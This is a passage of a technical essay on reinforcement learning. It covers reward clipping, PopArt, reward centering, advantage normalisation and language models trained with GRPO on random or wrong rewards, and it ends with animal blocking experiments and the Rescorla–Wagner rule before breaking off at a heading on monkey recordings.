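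Clipping the TD error mainly limits the size of an update, whereas clipping the reward changes the return and therefore which policy is best. When rewards are clipped to the range from −1 to 1, a pellet worth 25 points and a ghost worth 1,600 both count as 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that most nonzero rewards in these games lie outside that range, so a clipped learner maximises how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) groups reward clipping with training on one discount and evaluating on another, because both give the agent an objective that differs from the score used to judge it.

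### Rescaling the targets instead

Removing the clip alone doesn't work, because the updates become far too large in some games and far too small in others. The problem is worse in a network's lower layers, because the error that reaches them is multiplied by the output weights. Both the error and the weights grow with the targets, so doubling the targets quadruples the updates to those layers.

Van Hasselt and colleagues designed a method called PopArt to control the scale without changing the rewards. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets (reward plus discounted next value) and trains the network to predict

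(target − μ) / σ

Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt also adjusts the output layer so that the network's unnormalised predictions stay the same. If μ is 0, σ is 10 and the network outputs 2, the predicted value is 20. If μ and σ then change to 10 and 20, the output has to become 0.5, because 20 × 0.5 + 10 is still 20. Without this correction, one unusually large target would shift the predictions for every other state.

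"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" tested PopArt on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, a version of DQN that uses double Q-learning. It compared three versions: one with both clips, one without them, and one that replaced them with PopArt. For each game, it measured the median size of the gradient during training. With PopArt, 95% of these medians fell roughly between 1 and 20. With clipping they spanned almost four orders of magnitude, and with neither they spanned more than six, so no single step size could suit all the games.

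After 200 million frames of training, PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score, the median difference was only 0.4 percentage points in PopArt's favour, though scores on individual games differed far more.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped | Unclipped, with PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
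| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 98 | 1,172 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the PopArt agent's lower score partly to the discount of 0.99, which makes both agents disregard almost everything more than about a dozen seconds ahead. Clipping and the short horizon each make the objective differ from the score, but in this game clipping seems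 to have offset some of the harm done by the short horizon.

Van Hasselt and colleagues took the clipped agent's scores from an earlier paper, tuned their own step sizes only roughly, and removed two clips at once, so some of the differences could come from tuning or from the larger TD errors. The ghost hunting is harder to explain this way, because clipping the rewards removes the information that a ghost is worth more than a pellet.

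*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) separates the two changes better. It trained a single agent to play all 57 games with and without each change, using an actor-critic program called IMPALA. The scores are medians across games, as a percentage of human performance.

| | With reward clipping | Without reward clipping |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | barely 60% | close to 0% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110% | 101% |

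Clipping adds almost 60 points without PopArt but only 9 with it, so most of its benefit here seems to come from controlling the scale of the updates rather than from changing the objective. However, the median can hide large changes in opposite directions, as it did in the 2016 experiment. *Return-based Scaling* found that clipping gave a clearly higher mean score than the other methods it compared, and attributes this to the design of the games, many of which can be played well by collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size.

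PopArt didn't make a learner fully insensitive to reward scale in one recent test. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained an actor-critic on Catch, a simple game of catching falling objects, with all rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and 12 runs for each setting. With rewards 1,000 times larger, the learner scored 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it. At the normal scale, the scores were 0.993 and 0.975. With rewards 1,000 times smaller, both scores stayed below 0.01, about the level of random play. One possible cause of these low scores is small constants in the denominators, such as Adam's ε.

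### Subtracting the average reward

Rewards that are far from zero on average can also make accurate value estimates slow to learn. *Return-based Scaling* describes an Atari game with large negative rewards at every step. Networks usually start with value estimates near zero, and in this game it could take 500 million frames before the average estimate was accurate.

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, studied this problem in continuing tasks, which have no episodes. In such a task, the value of a state is approximately

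V(s) ≈ r/(1 − γ) + (how much better s is than average)

where r is the average reward per step under the policy. The first term is the same for every state, so it can't help the learner choose between actions, but it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with three states, A, B and C, visited in a cycle. The step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the others give 0, so r is 1. With γ = 0.8, the values are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. With γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The largest difference between states is about 2 in both cases, but at γ = 0.99 an error of 2% in one estimate is enough to hide it.

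Reward centering subtracts an estimate R̄ of the average reward inside the TD error:

δ = R − R̄ + γV(S′) − V(S)

The learner then adds a small multiple of δ to R̄ as well as to V(S). Using δ to update R̄ largely avoids the bias that a running average of past rewards, though simpler, would have in Q-learning. Q-learning learns about the best policy while sometimes acting at random, so the rewards it collects have a different average from those of the best policy.

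If R̄ and the values were exact, centering would leave every TD error unchanged. It lowers each value by r/(1 − γ), which raises γV(S′) − V(S) by r and cancels the r subtracted from the reward. Centering therefore changes how much a learner has to learn before its estimates are correct, but not the objective or the multipliers once they are correct.

Naik and colleagues tested this on a task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs for a set of servers. The agent gets a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for accepting a job, depending on the job's priority, and 0 for rejecting it. They ran Q-learning 50 times for 80,000 steps at each setting and recorded the typical size of the learned values late in training.

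| Discount γ | Learned values without centering | The same, times 1 − γ | Learned values with centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 2.7 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.9 | 2.7 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.5 | 1.4 | 0.51 |

Performance got worse as the discount γ approached 1 only in the runs without centering. The table suggests this was because the uncentered values had not finished learning. Multiplying them by 1 − γ should give roughly the average reward, and it gives about 2.7 at discounts of 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.999 it gives only 1.4, so those estimates had probably covered about half the distance to the correct offset when training ended.

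They also added −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward. Plain Q-learning behaved very differently across these versions of the task, while centered Q-learning behaved almost identically in all of them, because the average-reward estimate R̄ that it subtracts from each reward soon includes the added constant.

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial estimates helps explain the first result. With γ = 0.9, adding 8 to every reward has exactly the same effect on Q-learning as leaving the rewards unchanged and starting every estimate 80 lower. Any action the learner has tried then looks better than the untried ones, so it explores too little. Subtracting 8 is like starting every estimate 80 higher, which makes untried actions look attractive.

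Centering is unsuitable for episodic tasks, where subtracting a constant from every reward can change which policy is best. For instance, if the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, every centered reward would be 0.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, repeated these tests on a larger scale. They tested four algorithms suited to continuous movement, including PPO, on 15 simulated robot tasks, and also tested centering on six Atari games. Adding 100 to every reward lowered average performance in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, even though they subtracted the 100 when scoring. In about a dozen combinations, the agent ended up worse than one acting at random. Raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.999 also usually lowered performance, though it helped three of the four algorithms on a swimming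 task.

With centering, adding a constant to the rewards no longer harmed performance. On the robot tasks with their original rewards, centering improved performance by an average of 51%, 22%, 158% and 9% for the four algorithms. The 158% comes almost entirely from the swimming task, where a poor baseline inflated the relative gain; without that task, the same algorithm's average gain is about 7%. Wan and colleagues also revise Naik and colleagues' conclusion from small tasks that, with centering, a higher discount factor slows learning but does not lower final performance. In the larger tasks, final performance still fell at high discount factors, though much less than without centering.

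### What the critic contributes

The usual argument for advantages is that a critic makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested this in practice in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. They trained simulated robots to walk and hop with PPO and an older method, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

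At several points in training, they froze the policy and repeatedly estimated its gradient from fresh data. They compared these estimates with one another and with a nearly exact gradient, which for the humanoid robot they computed from ten million steps. With about 2,000 steps of data, the amount that standard programs use, the estimates agreed poorly with the nearly exact gradient, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The agreement got worse on harder tasks and later in training, yet the agents kept improving.

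The critics were also inaccurate. On a two-legged walking task, their values were off by about 50% from the true ones, even though they fitted their training targets well. Ilyas and colleagues then compared the agent's own critic, a nearly exact value function and zero as baselines for the same frozen policies. The nearly exact function made the gradient estimates much more consistent, but the agent's critic helped only slightly at the usual amount of data.

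Even so, agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. A small improvement in each gradient estimate may add up over thousands of updates, but Ilyas and colleagues leave open whether the critic does something besides reducing variance. This is plausible, since Chung and colleagues later found that two baselines with the same variance can lead a policy to commit to one action at different times. Nobody has shown that this effect explains the reward gap in the robot tasks.

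PPO also reuses each batch of data for several updates. These updates try to increase a *surrogate objective*, the average estimated advantage of the recorded actions, weighted by how much more or less probable each action has become. Ilyas and colleagues measured this objective and the true reward for policies near the current one. Early in training the two rose together, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. For PPO this remained so even with far more data. A correct formula for the advantage therefore doesn't guarantee that each update increases expected reward.

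### A quarter of a million agents

Changing one setting at a time can mislead when so many parts interact. To address this, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks. They grouped over 50 design choices by which were likely to interact and drew the settings within a group at random, always including the learning rate. For each option they reported the score that 5% of the agents using it exceeded, which is roughly what a user could expect after trying about 20 random settings of the other choices.

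Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) did better than estimating advantages from a fixed number of rewards plus one value estimate. Setting GAE's λ to 0.9 worked well on every task. The discount mattered a great deal, and 0.99 was a reasonable starting point. Normalising the critic's targets was essential on two tasks, helped slightly on two others and clearly hurt on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that this normalisation works by changing how fast the critic learns.

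They found that normalising advantages made little difference. This common step in PPO subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation. GRPO does something similar within a group of answers, whereas a PPO batch mixes many different states. The small effect is perhaps unsurprising, because they trained these agents with the Adam optimiser, which already adjusts for the scale of the gradient, and a randomly drawn learning rate can make up for much of the remaining difference in scale.

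Other experiments found larger effects. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), normalisation improved PPO on some robot tasks and made it worse on others. The paper interprets dividing by the standard deviation of the advantages as changing the step size during training, because that standard deviation fell quickly on some tasks and gradually rose on others. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found normalisation harmful for agents that navigate to a given point. It suggests that very small standard deviations inflate the updates early in training, and that estimates of the mean and standard deviation are unreliable later on.

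*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) also tested advantage normalisation, in language models trained by PPO with a critic. Without normalisation, the models earned about the same training reward and did better on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems held out from training. As a model comes close to solving its training problems, the true advantages shrink towards zero, so dividing by the standard deviation mostly magnifies estimation noise.

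This result is compatible with the one from 2020. Andrychowicz and colleagues scored robots on their average performance throughout one or two million steps, which favours fast learning, whereas the harm in the language models appeared after they had nearly fitted a fixed set of problems. The effect of a transformation depends on the task, the optimiser, the stage of training and how performance is scored, so an experiment can show that normalisation caused a difference in one program without showing that normalised advantages are a better signal in general. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the effect of normalising the critic's targets ranged from essential to harmful, and they advise users to check whether it helps on their own task.

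## Language models trained on random, wrong or one-sided rewards

If learning depends on the information in the reward, a model should learn nothing from a reward that ignores what it wrote. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models on mathematics problems with GRPO and replacing the correctness check with weaker or meaningless rewards. The problems, the update rule and the other settings stayed the same.

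The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available mathematics model. During training, it wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer got a reward of 0 or 1. Training used no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems.

| Reward | Answers that got a 1 | Change on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True | Correct answers | +29.1 |
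| Majority vote | Answers that matched the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Answers that matched a most common answer that was wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with probability ½ | +21.4 |
| Format | Answers with a result inside a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

Random rewards also worked when the probability of a reward of 1 was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, although the speed varied. At a probability of 0, the model did not change because every advantage was zero.

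The gains depended heavily on the model. Among eight further models, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models mostly improved with the substitute rewards, but the Llama and OLMo models usually stayed about the same or got worse. The gains also depended on the test. On the 2025 AIME, a competition whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the substitute rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true rewards did clearly better.

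The incorrect labels are answers that the model itself is likely to produce, so many are close to the truth, and reaching them usually takes much of the correct working. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a harsher reward that gave 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every correct one. On freshly generated arithmetic, this quickly made the model worse.

### What changed in the answers

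Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program as part of its answer and predicts the output without running the code. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. During training with random rewards, the share containing code eventually reached 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have produced roughly half of the actual gain, raising the overall score to about 59.5%.

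Shao and colleagues then manipulated the model's habit of using Python. When they made the untrained model begin every answer by saying it would use Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. When they gave the format reward only for answers without Python, training with it no longer improved the score. The incorrect-label reward still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so training must have brought out some useful habit besides writing code.

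The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is more accurate when it answers without code, and its accuracy rose as training made code rarer. Llama models wrote no code. A model's gain from an uninformative reward therefore seems to depend on its existing behaviours, but this doesn't explain why a random reward would strengthen the useful ones.

### How clipping could turn noise into a signal

Random rewards still produce updates. If a coin toss decides each reward in a group of 16 answers, about half get an advantage near +1 and the rest get one near −1, whatever they contain. When most of the answers are correct, the penalised ones are mostly correct too, which offsets the benefit of rewarding correct answers. Averaged over the coin tosses, every answer's advantage is zero, and so is the plain policy-gradient update.

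GRPO adds a step from PPO that breaks this symmetry. Like PPO, it reuses each batch of answers for several updates, eight in this experiment. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote the answers. For each token, the program computes the ratio

ρ = present probability / probability when the model wrote the answer

and the token contributes the smaller of two quantities to the objective:

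min[ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A]

Here A is the answer's advantage, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A token stops affecting the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.8 if its advantage is negative.

Suppose the advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The last three columns give the multiplier on the gradient of ρ.

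| Old probability | Present probability | Ratio | If A = +1 | If A = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.12 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.76 | +1 | 0 | +½ |
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 1.25 | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.75 | +1 | 0 | +½ |

A token that started with a probability of 0.85 can never reach the upper clipping limit, because 0.85 × 1.2 is 1.02 and no probability exceeds 1. Clipping can therefore push its probability up but never down. A token that started at 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry makes the model even more likely to write what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code.

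The argument treats each token separately, although the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the likely token has a probability of 0.85 and the only alternative has 0.15. The alternative leaves its permitted range when the likely token rises above 0.88 or falls below 0.82, and in both cases the average update pulls the likely token back towards 0.85. In log-odds, 0.82 is 0.22 from 0.85 and 0.88 is 0.26 from it, so random steps of equal size reach the lower edge more often, and clipping slightly favours the likely token in this example.

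### Training without the clip

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and random rewards then produced no reliable gain. The average probability of the model's tokens rose during training with clipping but stayed about level without it. However, two of the three methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third only deleted clipping from the code, and some of those runs still reached high accuracy. In June 2025 the team left the exact mechanism open, but in their revised abstract of February 2026 they gave clipping as the explanation.

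Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. The model's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible answers, fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so growing certainty can't be the whole cause of the improvement.

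They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because, with random rewards, the ordinary part keeps changing direction, so its total after n updates grows like √n. The total of a consistent correction would grow like n, and at a ratio of 17 it would match the ordinary part after about 300 updates. The runs by Shao and colleagues made about 2,400 updates in 300 steps. The successful runs without clipping are better evidence, because they show that a model can improve without it.

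Results from other algorithms give some support to the clipping account. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that, under random rewards, performance stayed flat with two simpler methods, including leave-one-out, but rose or fell considerably with PPO and GRPO. In a simple choice task without a language model, GRPO drifted towards options that were already likely, but REINFORCE did not. Clipping may therefore influence the direction in which noise changes a model without being necessary for a gain.

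Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If n of a group's G answers are correct, their true rewards exceed the group mean by a total of n(G − n)/G, which is 3 for 12 correct answers out of 16. With random rewards, this total is zero on average, so the expected damage, meaning the difference between the two totals, is also 3. The variance of the damage shrinks as n approaches G, which helps explain why accurate models fluctuate less. But random rewards remove the entire useful signal on average, whatever the value of n, so the calculation doesn't explain why a model would improve.

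### Memorised questions and low starting scores

A model that has seen the test might improve by learning to recall it. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each test question and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
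| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, many of which could not be solved from the part shown, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. Qwen improved steadily on these when trained with true rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve its performance.

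In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for recall of test answers. After training on wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of question and answer. Llama assigned lower probability to both. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower the score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons.

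LiveMathBench scores also rose a little in their comparison, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Recall is unlikely to explain this, and Yan and colleagues suggest that training instead led the model to present its solutions in a more suitable form.

Part of the gain on MATH-500 may come from how researchers measured the starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a fixed frame of markers around each question, sharply lowered the untrained Qwen models' scores. Much of the improvement only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it already reached without the template. Shao and colleagues report that the model's starting score is very sensitive to the prompt, and that even meaningless filler text can raise it considerably.

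Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely discussed papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues. Most reported scores for the untrained models well below those from official or standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score under a proper evaluation. But a better evaluation program might also raise the trained models' scores, so a fair comparison would run both models through the same program.

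Contamination doesn't always produce a gain, and it is hard to rule out as a cause. Chen and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved little, although it may have seen the same test questions. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps, before training broke down. They take this as evidence that contamination isn't the cause. But they also say that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on this test, so the result mainly shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

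### Gains on newly generated problems

In October 2026, Mao, Yu and colleagues published stronger evidence against contamination as the only explanation. For *Probe with Participation Trophies*, they generated arithmetic word problems and trained copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training.

An early copy, saved after 34 billion tokens, improved by less than one point with either true or random rewards. A copy from the end of the main training phase, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, gained an average of 79.5 points with true rewards but only 4.3 with random ones. The next copy was saved 5 billion tokens into *mid-training*, a later phase with more carefully selected and task-focused text. Its score started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points.

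The runs varied widely around that average. Four of the eight reached between 59% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. The average change across twelve copies from mid-training ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

Noise can also raise the average more easily when a model starts from a low score. Suppose random updates raise a model's log-odds of success by 2 in half of runs and lower them by 2 in the rest. From 13.5%, the scores would be about 54% and 2%, averaging 28%, which is 14 points above the start. This can't be the whole explanation, because the copy that started at 2.5% barely changed, and such noise wouldn't raise the average for a model that starts near 50%, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did.

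In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the last checkpoint from the main training phase and the first from mid-training on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. Each comparison had 16 pairs of runs.

| Model that wrote the answers | Average gain, main-phase copy | Average gain, mid-training copy |
|---|---|---|
| Main-phase copy | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Mid-training copy | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

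In each row, luck rewarded the same number of correct answers for both learners, so the damage calculation by Chen and colleagues can't explain why one gained more. The difference must come from what each learner already contained. The clipping account fits this result less badly, because Shao and colleagues expect the effect to depend on a model's existing habits.

The instruction in the prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random updates can therefore reach 68.5%, but choosing the best run requires the test answers, so a trainer without them could not count on that score.

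The evidence now favours the view that random rewards add variation to training, while the gains come from what the pretrained model already contains. For Qwen on MATH-500, the gains probably come partly from memorised questions, a preference for code and an answer format that the starting evaluation penalised. The OLMo results show that memorised test questions aren't necessary for gains. Clipping can bias the direction in which random updates move the model, but nobody has yet shown why random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B as regularly as Shao and colleagues report. In their revised abstract, they warn that large gains from random rewards need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

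### Learning only from right answers or only from wrong ones

A trainer can also check answers for correctness but train on only the correct ones or only the wrong ones. Positive-only training multiplies the update for each correct answer by 1, and negative-only training multiplies the update for each wrong answer by −1.

The first method's multiplier is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the second method's is 0 and −1. The two always differ by 1, which is a constant baseline. On average, both methods therefore follow the gradient of the success rate, provided that the current model writes the answers and the program neither clips nor normalises.

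Their individual updates are very different. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 50% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Treating these as three options with one logit each, and leaving out the step size, the changes are:

| Update | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only, after algebra | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Positive-only, after geometry | −0.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
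| Negative-only, after a wrong answer | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Average, either method | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.24 |

Each time positive-only training reinforces a solution by algebra, it makes an equally correct solution by geometry less likely. This continues after the model stops making mistakes, because every answer still gets a multiplier of 1, so chance alone can concentrate the model on one method. Negative-only training makes no updates once there are no wrong answers, so the model keeps its remaining variety.

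The lever experiments by Chung and colleagues suggest the same, so positive-only training would probably reduce variety more for a similar gain in accuracy. The loss would matter most to users who sample many answers and need only one to be right.

Negative-only training lowers the probability of the answer the model wrote and spreads that probability over all other answers, including wrong ones. If the model has almost no chance of solving a problem, penalising one mistake mainly makes other mistakes more likely.

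### Removing parts of GRPO

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) compared GRPO's components using a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One variant changed the averaging over an answer's tokens. A second also dropped the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. A third, the positive-only variant, also dropped the group mean. A fourth divided by the group mean instead of the standard deviation.

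After 80 steps, the four variants had average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%. Dr. GRPO scored highest, but its two runs beat standard GRPO by only 0.3 and 1.8 points, and runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. With two short runs per variant, the experiment can't detect small differences and gives little evidence about what would happen over thousands of steps.

The prompt and the learning rate mattered far more. With three worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model solved 18.3% of the problems. Without them it solved 0.08%, so more than 99% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one and produce no update. Tripling the learning rate lowered final accuracy by about 15 points.

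Clipping improved results when the training data were stale. Hou made 32 consecutive updates from each batch of answers, using true rewards. Two methods that clipped the probability ratio finished between 52.1% and 53.8%, about the same as training on fresh answers. Ignoring the ratio gave 48.1% and 49.1%, and using it without a clip gave 48.0% and 46.3%. Clipping helped here, whatever it does with random rewards, because it limits the influence of tokens whose probabilities have changed a lot.

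Hou also made the correctness check unreliable. Randomly reversing 10% of its results did no measurable harm, with the two runs keeping 91% and 106% of the gain from accurate rewards. With 30% reversed, the figures were 61% and 83%, measured on different questions after 60 steps. Reversing 50% would make the reward a coin toss, as in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Rewarding format alone kept only 30% and 16% of the gain, although 97% of the answers ended up in the right format.

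A random error affects good and bad answers alike, so it weakens the signal without changing which answers do better on average. If the check reverses a fraction ε of its verdicts, the expected reward is

(1 − 2ε) × true reward + ε

Contrary to Hou's argument, GRPO's normalisation doesn't exactly cancel the factor 1 − 2ε, because it uses the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, which are still 0 or 1. In a large group with half its answers correct, a 10% error rate reduces a correct answer's average advantage from 1 to 0.8. Adam's rescaling may make up for some of this reduction, and with only two runs a small remaining effect would be hard to see.

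### Large advantages for lucky guesses

An accurate check can also reward an answer the model guessed. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that the only correct answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, whether the model worked it out or guessed.

A model that always guesses on a question with four options will get about 4 of 16 answers right. If a model works out the answer 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, its success rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5%, and more than two thirds of its correct answers are guesses.

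Over enough answers, GRPO still favours reasoning over guessing in this example, and the lucky guesses mostly add noise. Before any division by the standard deviation, a guess has an average advantage of −0.075, because it succeeds 25% of the time and the model's overall rate is 32.5%. Reasoning that always succeeds has an advantage of +0.675. Lucky guesses become a more serious problem when reasoning rarely does better than a guess, or when a few large updates change the model before the noise averages out.

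The problem is also smaller for ordinary mathematics than one figure in the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues classify 56% of the problems in a common training set as having answers from a limited range, but averaged across their categories, a blind guess of the right type would succeed on only about 1.5% of the whole set. For example, a random whole number between −100 and 100 is right only 0.5% of the time.

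Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same advantage c and every wrong answer

−c × (number correct / number wrong)

This keeps the total at zero. A single correct answer among 16 now gets c instead of 3.87, but a single wrong answer gets −15c. Within a group, correct and wrong answers keep the same relative weights as in GRPO, so the method can't separate a guess from a reasoned answer to the same question. SignBalance changes only the weight of each group. GRPO gives a group with 15 correct answers the same overall scale as a group with one, while SignBalance makes it 15 times larger. In large groups, the implied objective becomes −log(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so training concentrates on questions that the model already answers correctly almost every time.

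Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. Each of the last two columns shows the model's average score on four tests.

| Method | Open-ended answers | Limited answer choices |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.0% | 38.5% |
| DAPO | 29.7% | 42.8% |
| SignBalance | 30.1% | 43.1% |

SignBalance gained 4.5 points over GRPO on the tests where guessing is easiest and almost nothing elsewhere, as its designers predicted. However, some of the tests are small. Its gain on AMC, from 6.0% to 10.8%, is four questions out of 83. DAPO did nearly as well on the tests with limited choices, although it still gives a lone correct answer an advantage of 3.87. Dr. GRPO, which removes the division that produces the 3.87, averaged 34.23% over all eight tests, against 34.24% for GRPO.

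## Experiments on animals and the dopamine signal

Researchers study what drives learning in animals by looking for situations where learning from reward and learning from prediction errors would lead to different behaviour. Most research on brain signals that might act as the multiplier concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release across large parts of the brain.

### Blocking and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

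In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin trained rats with a cue that reliably predicted an outcome, then added a second cue and kept the outcome the same. When he later presented the second cue alone, the rats hardly responded to it. The first cue had *blocked* learning about the second, although the outcome had followed both. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit this discovery with ruling out the idea that animals learn about any cue that closely precedes a reward.

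In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that explains blocking. In a simplified form, every cue present on a trial changes its associative strength V by

ΔV = α(R − V_total)

where R is the size of the reward and V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The bracket is like a TD error for a whole trial, without the value of a next state.

Suppose R is 1 and α is 0.2. One group of rats gets 20 trials with a tone, which raise the tone's strength to 0.988, and then 10 trials with the tone and a light together. A control group gets only the 10 combined trials. The table shows the light's final strength under this rule and two alternatives.

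| Multiplier | Light's strength, blocking group | Light's strength, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Reward minus the light's own prediction | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reward minus the prediction from all cues | 0.006 | 0.50 |

Both groups receive the same ten rewards after the light, so a rule that multiplies by reward or computes a separate error for each cue can't produce a difference between them. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can produce one because it uses a single error for all the cues present. The tone already predicts nearly all of the reward when the light first appears, so this shared error is only 0.012.

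A reward that is smaller than predicted weakens the cues before it, as in TD learning. If a tone and a light each predict one food pellet, together they predict two. A single pellet then gives an error of −1, and both cues lose strength until each predicts about half a pellet. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes this effect, called *over-expectation*, in rats.

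Blocking has other possible explanations. According to the comparator hypothesis, the animal learns about the added cue but responds to it weakly because a stronger cue is available for comparison. Nasser and colleagues call the evidence contradictory. But in some experiments, repeatedly presenting the first cue without reward brought back responses to the blocked one, which is hard to explain if the animal had learned nothing about it.

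Dudhabhate and Costa also report that changing the reward when the second cue appears can restore learning about that cue. The rule explains this when the reward gets larger. But changing the reward's sensory properties can have the same effect, and a rule that represents reward as a single number can't explain that if the animal likes both rewards equally.

### Recordings from monkeys

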